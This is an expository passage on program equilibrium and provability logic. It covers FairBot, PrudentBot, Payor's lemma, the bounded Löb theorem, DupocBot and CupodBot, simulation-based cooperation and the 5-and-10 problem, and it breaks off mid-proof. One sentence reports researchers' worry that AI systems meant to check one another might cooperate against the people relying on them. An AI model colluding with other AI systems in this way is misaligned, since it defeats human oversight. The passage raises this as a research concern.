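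Moving both tests to PA+1 doesn't solve the problem. PrudentBot would then defect against DefectBot only because PA+1 doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot would therefore require the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 doesn't prove, so PrudentBot would again defect against itself. The DefectBot test has to use a stronger theory than the cooperation test.

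With the tests in the right theories, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. In both matches, GL proves that the opponent passes the DefectBot test, so that condition can be dropped from PrudentBot's definition. This leaves PB(X) ↔ □X(PB), which is FairBot's rule, and mutual cooperation follows by the Löbian circle. PrudentBot is also unexploitable if PA is sound, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does.

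PrudentBot could cooperate with more opponents, at no risk, if it used a theory stronger than PA+1 to check that they defect against DefectBot. A comment beneath *Is there only one FairBot* (2026) describes an agent that cooperates if PA proves that *PA proves* that its opponent cooperates, so its rule has two boxes where FairBot's has one. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but proving that it defects against DefectBot requires PA+2, so PrudentBot defects against it. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for this check would cooperate with it.

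### The matches on the chain of worlds

The chain of worlds gives all these results by direct calculation. Each row shows the move of the program named first:

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
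| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

FairBot's definition reduces to □⊥ against DefectBot, which is true only at world 0. When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, the test for cooperation always succeeds, which leaves □(¬□⊥ → ⊥). This is equivalent to □□⊥, which is true at worlds 0 and 1. Therefore, only PA+2 and stronger theories prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, whereas PA+1 already proves that it defects against DefectBot.

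With these moves, PrudentBot scores 3 points against CooperateBot, 1 against DefectBot, and 2 each against FairBot and another PrudentBot. No program could do better against any of these four opponents. No program can score more than 1 against DefectBot, or more than 2 against FairBot or PrudentBot, since neither of those two can be exploited.

Every entry for world 0 is C, because PA proves everything there. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot and PrudentBot would cooperate even with DefectBot, because both programs cooperate if a proof exists and defect by default. transhumanist_atom_understander, in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (2026), objects to the default because a running program can't wait for an endless search to fail. It has to stop at some maximum proof length and defect then.

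The alternative in that post is to go through all proofs in order, with one sentence whose proof triggers cooperation and another whose proof triggers defection. The first attempt turned out to be FairBot again. It could defect only if PA were inconsistent, so it ran forever against DefectBot. Five days later, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) described a version that stops and defects against DefectBot and cooperates with itself. It still cooperates with CooperateBot. This version cooperates when it finds a proof of "PA proves that you cooperate" and defects when it finds a proof of "your defection has an earlier proof than mine". If PA is inconsistent, the program's move depends on the order of the search. transhumanist_atom_understander found the two sentences by brute-force search and gives no rationale for them.

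### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

PrudentBot's treatment of an opponent depends partly on how that opponent would play against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent needs some test of this kind to cooperate mutually with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. If an agent of rank 0 cooperates mutually with FairBot, PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, just as PA proves that CooperateBot does. The agent then can't tell the two apart, so it cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

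This also holds for agents that reason about their own move, so it rules out a natural replacement for PrudentBot. A proposal in the discussion beneath *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* was an agent that involves no third party. It cooperates if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates if the agent provably cooperates, and that the opponent defects if the agent provably defects. The post's author later found that this agent could not prove what it needed to about FairBot, because showing that FairBot defects requires assuming consistency inside the agent's own proof, where that assumption is not available. No other modal agent without a third party could have succeeded either, since every such agent has rank 0.

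### No best modal agent

PrudentBot does as well as possible against four simple opponents, but no program can do this against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Luca Anderlini and David Canning had already proved related impossibility results for programs that read each other's code. Modal agents can't single out a program this way because they can't recognise an opponent's source code, but Barasz and colleagues describe three agents that are obstacles to any modal agent being the best of its class.

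**TrollBot** cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 2 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot score only 1, because they defect against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Any agent can therefore lose points in one match because of a sensible move in another.

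JustBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. X's move against JustBot itself has no effect on JustBot's choice. The best reply is to cooperate with FairBot, earning 2, and defect against JustBot, earning 3. A program that recognises FairBot's source code can do this, but a modal agent can't, because JustBot and FairBot provably make the same move against every opponent, and a modal agent has to treat two such programs alike.

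**WaitFairBot** is a family of agents, one for each number K. If □ᴷ⊥ stands for ⊥ with K boxes in front, and W for the agent with number K, the definition is:

W(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W))

WaitFairBot (W) is a FairBot that first requires a number of consistency statements to be true. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will not reach mutual cooperation with W if K is large enough. They only sketch the proof, but it is fairly short when written using the chain of worlds. The first half of W's definition is false at worlds 0 to K, so W defects against everyone there. Suppose that X defects against DefectBot at world n and at every later world, and that K is at least n. X's move at world K depends only on what its opponent does at lower worlds, where W defects just as DefectBot does. So X defects against W at world K. This makes the second half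 of the definition false at every later world, so W defects there too. An agent that uses stronger theories can cooperate with W for larger values of K, but for each agent there is some K that is too large.

These results don't rule out every useful definition of "best". Barasz and colleagues left the question open, and suggested that agents whose definitions can quantify over all opponents might avoid some of the obstacles. They also argued that PrudentBot may be good enough in practice, since nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot that arose naturally. They did not formalise this judgement about likely opponents. Their argument is less persuasive for WaitFairBot, which differs from FairBot only in how much consistency it requires before cooperating.

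### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

The argument for preferring PrudentBot to FairBot is that it gains an extra point against CooperateBot by defecting. One could object that a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates is behaving well, and that exploiting a trusting opponent is not a good goal.

Barasz and colleagues reply that this objection treats CooperateBot as a person. Many things that cannot predict us can be described as playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with us. In their example, someone with a cold decides whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, the virus is a CooperateBot, and "cooperating" with it means going out and infecting one's friends, which nobody would feel obliged to do in return.

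The payoffs should include everything that matters to the player, so if the player cares about what happens to the opponent, the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the opponent can predict the player and respond, it isn't a CooperateBot. The reply therefore seems right for the game as defined, but it doesn't justify exploiting trusting people in situations that only resemble the game.

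Defecting against CooperateBot also has a practical advantage. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot scores as well as everyone else, so CooperateBots can accumulate by chance. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can prosper by exploiting them. PrudentBots would keep CooperateBots out, but FairBots score as well as PrudentBots in a population of PrudentBots, so FairBots could accumulate and let CooperateBots in later. A population of CliqueBots is stable because CliqueBots defect against every program that differs from them, though this also makes them brittle.

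### What the results leave open

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". The setting is artificial because each player receives a reliable copy of the other's exact source code, and even versions with a limit on proof length might need impractically long computations. People can sometimes read each other well, but this is only remotely like reading source code. Governments and corporations may be closer to the model, though Barasz and colleagues don't think the results apply straightforwardly to them either. Barasz and colleagues claim to have shown that a decision theory that cooperates in such cases is possible, not that it is practical.

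The Prisoner's Dilemma is also easy in one respect, because it has only one outcome that two similar players would naturally agree on. In games with several such outcomes, programs like FairBot would still have to settle on one to aim for, and the theorems don't help with this. Barasz and colleagues listed games with more than two players as another open problem.

### Payor's lemma

A later result makes cooperation in larger groups easier to prove. It uses a lemma due to James Payor:

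*If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.*

The proof takes six lines:

1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by conditions (a) and (b).
3. PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by (a).
6. PA ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof uses neither a self-referential auxiliary sentence ψ nor condition (c). Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that begins by proving Löb's theorem.

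Critch used the lemma for three agents, and the same method works for any finite number. Let A, B and C say that the respective agents cooperate, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C, "everyone cooperates". Each agent has its own proof system, which extends PA. Write □ₐ for provability in the first agent's system, and □ᴱ for provability in all three. The first agent's rule is:

□ₐ(□ᴱE → E) → A

The other two agents follow the same rule, each using its own proof system. If all three systems prove □ᴱE → E, all three agents cooperate, so □ᴱ(□ᴱE → E) → E. This is the assumption of Payor's lemma with E for x and □ᴱ for □, so E is provable.

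In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that the group would cooperate if there were a proof that it cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can verify that the group is trustworthy. A proof that the group cooperates would be enough to verify this, so the members would cooperate if there were such a proof. The group is therefore trustworthy. The members can verify this by the same reasoning, so they cooperate.

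With two players, the corresponding rule for an agent A facing an opponent B is:

A ↔ □(□A → B)

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, whereas this agent looks for a proof of □A → B, which says that its opponent cooperates (B) if there is a proof that the agent itself cooperates (A). The rule seems more generous than FairBot's. Because the conditional is material, a proof that □A is false would also establish it, and the agent would then cooperate whatever its opponent did. But by Löb's theorem, PA, if consistent, never proves of any sentence that it is unprovable, so there is no such proof.

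The two rules always give the same move. In the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Payor derived A ↔ □B from the new rule. In one direction, a proof of B gives a proof of □A → B, so □B implies A. In the other direction, A is equivalent to a sentence that begins with a box, so condition (c) gives A → □A and then A → □□A. If A holds, there are therefore proofs of □A → B and of □A, which together give a proof of B. *Is there only one FairBot* reaches the same conclusion by substituting □B for A in the new rule and using the uniqueness of fixed points.

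That post also asks whether every unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself is FairBot. A reply shows that this is true for formulas without nested boxes. Only four unexploitable agents have such formulas, up to provable equivalence, and FairBot is the only one of them that cooperates with itself. For longer formulas, the agent with two boxes that PrudentBot defects against is a counterexample.

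In the logic of provability, Payor's lemma gives a shorter proof but no new two-player agent. In *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the proof that two agents built on Payor's lemma cooperate goes two worlds deep in a Kripke frame, while the post's version of the argument from Löb's theorem goes four deep.

Payor's Lemma may matter more when agents reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) explains why Löb's theorem fails in that setting. Someone can be almost certain that "if I believe x, then x is true" while giving x a very low probability. If □ means "I believe", then □(□x → x) holds but □x does not, which contradicts Löb's axiom.

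*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) reads □x as "x has probability greater than c", for a fixed number c between 0 and 1. Condition (a) still holds, because a provable sentence has probability 1. Condition (b) fails, because if c is 0.9, both x and x → y can have probability 0.92 while y has only 0.84. But the proof of Payor's lemma uses (b) only once, at line 2, where the implication is provable. The conclusion is then at least as probable as the premise, so the proof remains valid.

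This does not yet give uncertain agents a safe way to cooperate. The argument that Payor's rule is equivalent to FairBot's, and therefore unexploitable, doesn't carry over because it used condition (c) and the full strength of (b). The agents would also need probabilities for statements about their own probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) argued that an existing logic of this kind supports the lemma and group cooperation, but its author later added a note calling the framing "somewhat confused". *Comparing Payor & Löb* tries to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure but leaves the probabilistic case unsolved. LessWrong's reference page on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalisation as only a possibility.

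## Cooperation when proof search is limited

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate if a suitable proof exists, however long it is. A program that runs on a computer has to stop searching at some proof length, say k characters, and take a default action if it has found no proof.

The limit on proof length can change a program's choice even against a very simple opponent. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

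### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over

Let □ₖφ be the arithmetical sentence "φ has a PA proof of at most k characters". Löb's theorem fails if □ is simply replaced with □ₖ, because PA can prove □ₖφ → φ without proving φ. For a fixed k, there are only finitely many texts to check. If one of them proves φ, then PA proves φ, and hence □ₖφ → φ. If none does, PA can prove ¬□ₖφ by checking them all, and □ₖφ → φ follows. PA therefore proves □ₖφ → φ for every sentence φ, including false ones.

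PA can't prove in a single proof that □ₖ⊥ → ⊥ holds for every k, because it would then prove its own consistency. A bounded version of Löb's theorem therefore has to use a family of sentences p(k), one for each k, and a single proof that covers them all.

The argument also has to keep track of lengths. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adds lengths to Löb's three conditions:

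- **(a)** If φ has a proof of at most n characters, PA proves that it does.
- **(b)** If φ → χ has a proof of a characters and φ has a proof of b characters, then χ has a proof of at most a + b + c characters, where c is a constant.
- **(c)** If φ has a proof of at most n characters, then the sentence "φ has a proof of at most n characters" has a proof of at most E(n) characters.

PA can prove (b) and (c). The proof expansion function E bounds how much longer a proof becomes when it is described and checked in PA. The original proof of Löb's theorem goes from a proof of the auxiliary sentence ψ to a proof of φ, and then to φ itself. By (b) and (c), the proof of φ is longer than the proof of ψ. If both proofs had the same length limit, the proof of φ might exceed it, and the last step would then fail.

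### The bounded theorem

Critch assumes a version of PA in which writing the number k takes about log k characters and proofs can introduce abbreviations. The theorem is:

*Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable k, and let t be a computable function with t(k) ≻ E(O(log k)). If PA proves that □ₜp(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number k₀ such that PA proves p(k) for all k > k₀.*

Here □ₜp(k) means that p(k) has a proof of at most t(k) characters, and O(log k) stands for a quantity that is at most a constant multiple of log k. The growth condition requires t(k) to eventually exceed M·E(C log k) for all constants M and C. Critch expects E(n) to be at most proportional to n in practical proof systems. If so, t(k) only has to outgrow every constant multiple of log k, which t(k) = k does.

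Logarithms appear because writing the number k takes about log k characters. A proof that covers every k has a fixed length, and a few added lines that apply it to a particular k turn it into a proof about that number.

The proof resembles the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem, but ψ now refers to proofs much shorter than t(k). Choose a short length s(k) that outgrows log k and a medium length m(k) that outgrows E(s(k)), with t(k) outgrowing m(k). If E is linear and t(k) = k, then s(k) = (log₂ k)² and m(k) = √k will do. For k = 10¹², these lengths are about 1,600 and 1,000,000 characters. From line 3 on, each statement is for all sufficiently large k:

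1. PA ⊢ ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)), by a version of the diagonal lemma that allows a parameter.
2. For each k, the left-to-right half of line 1 has a proof of O(log k) characters, because a single proof covers every k.
3. PA ⊢ □ₛψ(k) → (□ₘ□ₛψ(k) → □ₜp(k)), from line 2 by using (b) twice. The proof of p(k) has at most s(k) + m(k) + O(log k) characters, which is less than t(k).
4. PA ⊢ □ₛψ(k) → □ₘ□ₛψ(k), by (c), because m(k) is larger than E(s(k)).
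5. PA ⊢ □ₛψ(k) → p(k), from lines 3 and 4 and the supposition that □ₜp(k) → p(k).
6. PA ⊢ ψ(k), because line 5 is the right-hand side of line 1.
7. PA ⊢ □ₛψ(k), because the argument so far is one proof for all large k. Each ψ(k) therefore has a proof of O(log k) characters, which is less than s(k).
8. PA ⊢ p(k), from lines 5 and 7.

The theorem needs a whole family of sentences because of line 7. A separate proof of ψ(k) for each k might be longer than s(k).

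### DupocBot

Critch and colleagues named two programs after their rules: DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). In outline:

```
def DupocBot_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "opp(DupocBot_k) == C"):
        return C
    return D

def CupodBot_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "opp(CupodBot_k) == D"):
        return D
    return C
```

DupocBot(k) is FairBot with its proof search limited to proofs of at most k characters. Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". PA can prove from the source code that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then DupocBot(k) finds one and cooperates. This is the hypothesis of the bounded theorem with t(k) = k, so two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate when k is large enough.

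Most people expect two DupocBots to defect against each other. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, and around 95% of them guessed defection after discussing the question in small groups for five minutes. They usually reasoned that DupocBot would have to prove that it proves that it proves, and so on, and that no finite proof could contain this regress.

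The proof avoids this regress by using ψ, as it does when searches are unlimited. The guess is correct only for small k, where no proof fits within the limit and both copies defect. The theorem guarantees a threshold for k but doesn't calculate it.

Critch also proved that two programs can cooperate even if their source code and search limits differ. This proof also appears in the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019). The result applies to programs whose search limit grows with the length ℓ of the opponent's source code. A program with parameter k is *G-fair* if PA proves that it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters. Any two G-fair programs cooperate once both parameters are large enough, provided that G is increasing and G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ) for some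 function f with E(O(log k)) ≺ f(k) ≺ k. If E is linear, we can take f(k) = (log₂ k)², and the condition becomes G(ℓ) > 6ℓ².

The argument also works when the agents act partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and then cooperates with probability q itself. For large k and q ≥ 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.99, the probability of mutual cooperation is at least 98%.

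### CupodBot and the open problems

Two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other when k is large, by the same theorem with p(k) as "CupodBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)". This is surprising because CupodBot seems the friendlier of the two programs. It defects only when it has proved that its opponent will, so it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. DupocBot protects itself but may defect against a cooperator. Critch and colleagues warn that greater openness could lead two institutions to defect if each cooperates only because it lacks evidence that the other will defect. They recommend that such institutions adopt a policy more like DupocBot's before opening their workings to each other.

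The paper lists ten open problems. Three of them ask for the result of a match: DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The other seven ask for:

- a proof of Löb's theorem that refers to itself directly, without the auxiliary sentence ψ
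- conditions under which a population containing DupocBots comes to reward cooperation that is easy to verify
- a DupocBot that cooperates with itself on an ordinary computer
- a version of GL that keeps track of proof lengths
- an extension of Barasz and colleagues' program for working out matches, so that it also reports how long each search has to be
- a PrudentBot with a length limit
- a program for a game with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection; the program should aim for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroach only if it can prove neither

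Symmetry alone does not settle how DupocBot and CupodBot play against each other, as Critch and colleagues pointed out. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged. If that guaranteed opposite moves, DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. But the proof checker is not mirrored along with the programs, so a sentence about cooperation might have a proof of k characters while the matching sentence about defection needs k + 1.

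### Exchanging C and D

Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem by choosing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Their system, S, is PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and a new axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. The length of a proof is its number of symbols. Swapping the two constants throughout a proof in S gives another proof in S of the same length.

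It is harder to make sentences about programs change correctly when the two constants are swapped. S can refer to a program only through its code number, and an ordinary numeral stays the same after the swap. Duclaux and colleagues therefore named each program with an instruction to take the smaller of two code numbers, the program's own and its mirror image's, and fill in the actions using the two constants. Swapping the constants in DupocBot's name then produces CupodBot's name.

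In their match, DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates, and CupodBot(k) searches for a proof that DupocBot(k) defects. Swapping C and D turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible because S is sound. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every k. The argument is made outside S, so S doesn't have to prove that either search fails. It does depend on the symmetry of S, and a system that treats C and D differently would need a separate argument.

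Duclaux and colleagues also refuted the claim in Example 5.3(a) of the original paper, by Critch and colleagues, that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects against every program once k is large enough. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which as a material conditional is the same as "p or q". A proof of p gives a proof of "p or q" with one more step, and DIMCID then defects. So p is true if it has a proof a little shorter than k, and from this the bounded theorem proves p without using anything about q. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID acts on a spurious proof, since "If I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true only because DIMCID does not cooperate.

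This settles DupocBot against DIMCID as well. DIMCID always defects for large k, so DupocBot finds no proof of cooperation and both defect.

Duclaux and colleagues checked all of this in Lean 4, including the proof lengths. AI agents wrote most of the formalization's roughly 159,000 lines over two months, working from the authors' definitions and theorem statements. To trust the results, a reader has to check ten definitions and rely on an existing library of logic, and Lean checks the rest. About 96,000 of the lines prove a version of condition (c) in which E is a polynomial of degree 16. Critch and colleagues had assumed the condition with a linear E. The polynomial is enough because the argument applies E only to proof lengths that are powers of log k, and the result is still far smaller than k when k is large.

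### A failed search and a short proof that it fails

The remaining matches are difficult when one program cooperates or defects because its search fails, and its opponent has to prove that the search fails. If a search up to length k finds nothing, S can prove this by checking every text up to that length, but the proof may be much longer than k.

Duclaux and colleagues show with an example that such a proof can't always fit within the same limit. AntiBot searches for a proof in S, of length at most k, that AntiBot defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search can't succeed, because AntiBot would then cooperate although S had proved that it defects. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. Any proof in S that AntiBot defects because its search fails must be longer than k, or the search would have found it. The statement that AntiBot defects is therefore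 true but has no proof within the limit, much as Gödel's sentence is true but has no proof in PA.

The same difficulty is why PrudentBot, when searches are unlimited, uses PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues gave both of PrudentBot's tests the same proof system and the same limit of k symbols. This program exists, which answers the open problem as Critch and colleagues stated it, and it defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot, as it should. But whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with itself, is still an open question. To cooperate, it has to prove within k symbols that a search of length k fails. One could give the DefectBot test a higher limit than the other test, but the proof of failure may be far longer than k.

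The undecided matches are connected to a known problem in logic. For each number n, S proves that none of its own proofs of length at most n ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any such proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. Duclaux and colleagues report that nobody knows whether a proof of about n symbols exists. If PrudentBot's search for evidence about DupocBot succeeded, such a proof would exist.

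The outcome of CupodBot against CIMCIC is also undecided for this reason. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both programs cooperate. If CIMCIC finds no proof but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Among the twelve programs in the paper's main comparison, Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings and reduced the other nine to questions of this kind.

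### DupocBot in a population

Duclaux and colleagues used these results for a first test of whether DupocBots make a population more cooperative. They took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and let each program's share of the population grow when it scored above average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

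This assumed that the searches in the undecided matches fail. If they succeed, 959 populations reach full cooperation and the other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends. With two more programs added, one of which defects specifically against DupocBot, the share was 97.5% under the original assumption. DupocBot does well in these populations, but the results depend on which programs are present and don't establish the general conditions that Critch and colleagues asked for.

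Duclaux and colleagues then relaxed the assumption that programs can read each other exactly. Each program received only a probability distribution over its possible opponents, and cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a total probability of at least α. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. When the information reflected how programs behave and α was 0.8, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.48. With α = 1, it required full transparency. DupocBot is also no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation in this setting, because its actual opponent may not be one of those it proved would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these thresholds because they worry that AI systems meant to check one another might instead cooperate against the people relying on them.

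### Simulating the opponent

Instead of searching for proofs, a program can simulate its opponent, provided that the chain of simulations eventually stops. Caspar Oesterheld proposed such a program in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent's response to it and copies the result (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

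When two of these programs meet, each call cooperates outright with probability ε, which ends the chain. Every earlier call copies this result, so both players always cooperate. If ε = 0.05, each player's chain has 20 calls on average, counting the first, and about 0.6% of chains have more than 100.

The drawback is that opponents can exploit the program slightly. It cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so with the payoffs used earlier it scores 0.95 on average instead of 1, and DefectBot averages 1.10. DefectBot would still do better by cooperating, which would score 2. An opponent that cooperates with probability c scores 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c on average. This increases with c when ε is below one half, so the opponent does best by always cooperating.

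With three players, the method may never finish running. A program that simulates both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε simulations on average, or 1.9 when ε = 0.05, and each of these starts another 1.9 on average. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this, but the program may be unable to tell whom to punish, because if player 2 defects in the simulation, it may only be punishing player 3.

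Cooper and colleagues ensure that nested simulations halt by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and this count limits how many levels of simulation it can start. It passes each program it simulates a shortened copy of the sequence, which gives that program a smaller count, so the nesting eventually ends. The programs then behave like players in a repeated game in which each round can depend on all earlier ones.

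Tennenholtz proved that programs which compare source code can reach any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, the lowest that the others can hold it to. Cooper and colleagues later proved nearly the same for simulating programs with shared random numbers, but they required each player to get strictly more than its minimax payoff. Their result includes payoffs that need the players to coordinate their random choices.

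Without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues recovered a similar result for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one of these games, since a player gets 2 points if the opponent cooperates and 1 point for defecting. These results exclude programs that deliberately never halt.

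### Proof or simulation

Simulation is currently more practical than proof search for two players who can run each other's code. Running an opponent twenty times is usually feasible, while checking every text of up to k characters for a proof takes time that grows exponentially with k. Simulation also works on opponents that are hard to analyse, such as large neural networks, where it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

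Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem does not depend on the order in which a program checks proofs. If both copies of DupocBot try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works when the programmers know in advance what kind of opponent to expect. With unfamiliar opponents, the program needs a search method that finds the right proof quickly. Whether DupocBot can do this on an ordinary computer was one of the ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues worked out their matches by proving theorems about the programs, because completing the searches would be impractical.

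Proof works better when even a small risk of exploitation is unacceptable, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. DupocBot also needs no random numbers, and its proof search always ends, even if running the opponent would go on forever.

Programmers don't all have to choose the same method, because DupocBot can also cooperate with Oesterheld's program. Suppose there is a proof of at most k characters that Oesterheld's program always cooperates with DupocBot(k), whatever its random choices. DupocBot(k) then finds this proof and cooperates, so every simulation of DupocBot(k) returns cooperation, and Oesterheld's program does always cooperate. By the bounded theorem, both cooperate when k is large enough. However, Oesterheld's program has to run DupocBot's entire proof search to simulate it, so in this match it is no faster than DupocBot.

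## How a valid proof can lead an agent to the worse choice

FairBot and its relatives follow fixed rules about which proof leads to which move, without comparing payoffs. An agent alone in a known world seems to have an easier task, since it only has to work out what each action would yield and choose the best one. Slepnev's 2010 agent does this successfully using proofs, but similar agents that search for proofs a little differently can take $5 when they could have taken $10.

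### The first proof-searching agent

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* finishes its whole search, up to a maximum proof length, before it picks the theorem with the highest u:

```
def A():
    found = []
    for proof in all_proofs(max_length):
        if proof proves "A() = a → U() = u" for some a, u:
            found.append((u, a))
    u, a = max(found)
    return a
```

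Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10, and U() returns the amount taken. The source code of U() yields short proofs of A() = 5 → U() = 5 and A() = 10 → U() = 10. Taking $10 returns the higher number, so the agent should take it. But its list of theorems may also include spurious ones, which hold only because the agent does not take the action they mention.

If PA is sound, spurious theorems cannot lead this agent to the worse choice. Whichever action it takes, the theorem behind the choice has a true first part, so its second part is also true and the agent gets the u stated there. The list contains A() = 10 → U() = 10, so the highest u on it is at least 10. If the agent took $5, U() would have to return at least 10, but it would return 5. So the agent takes $10. A spurious theorem such as A() = 10 → U() = 0 does no harm, because the list also contains the theorem with u = 10.

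This also explains how the agent can consider an action it will not take. If it found a short proof that A() ≠ 5, a few more lines would prove A() = 5 → U() = 1000. The agent would then take $5, and PA would have proved a false statement, A() ≠ 5. Any proof that the agent won't take $5 must therefore be so long that adding those lines would exceed the agent's limit on proof length.

Commenters on Slepnev's post explained why the agent doesn't get into trouble by finding our argument that it takes $10. The argument assumes that the agent will not find a proof that taking $5 yields more than 10, and the agent could establish this only by assuming that its own proof system is consistent. Slepnev concluded that a deterministic program can know its own code perfectly and still have a usable notion of what it "could" do.

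The agent is safe only because it completes the search and the theorem about $10 is within the limit. Completing the search is slow, so a programmer might prefer to have the agent stop once it has found one theorem for each action. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), described Slepnev's system in this form and showed how it could fail. An agent might prove two true theorems, A() = 5 → U() = 5 and A() = 10 → U() = 1, then compare 5 with 1 and take $5.

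### The 5-and-10 problem

It remains to show that an agent can actually find such a pair of theorems. *Embedded Agency* uses an agent that takes $10 unless it can prove that $5 is better:

```
def U():
    return A()

def A():
    for proof in all_proofs(max_length):
        if proof proves "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and
                         (A() = 10 → U() = y)" with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
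```

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. It looks as though the search must fail, since $5 is not better than $10. But let X be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0", or in symbols (A() = 5 → U() = 5) ∧ (A() = 10 → U() = 0). Leaving the length limit aside for a moment:

1. PA ⊢ □X → A() = 5, from the source of A(), because a proof of X is a proof of the required kind, with x = 5 and y = 0.
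2. PA ⊢ A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the source of U().
3. PA ⊢ A() = 5 → ¬(A() = 10), because A() returns only one number.
4. PA ⊢ ¬(A() = 10) → (A() = 10 → U() = 0), a tautology.
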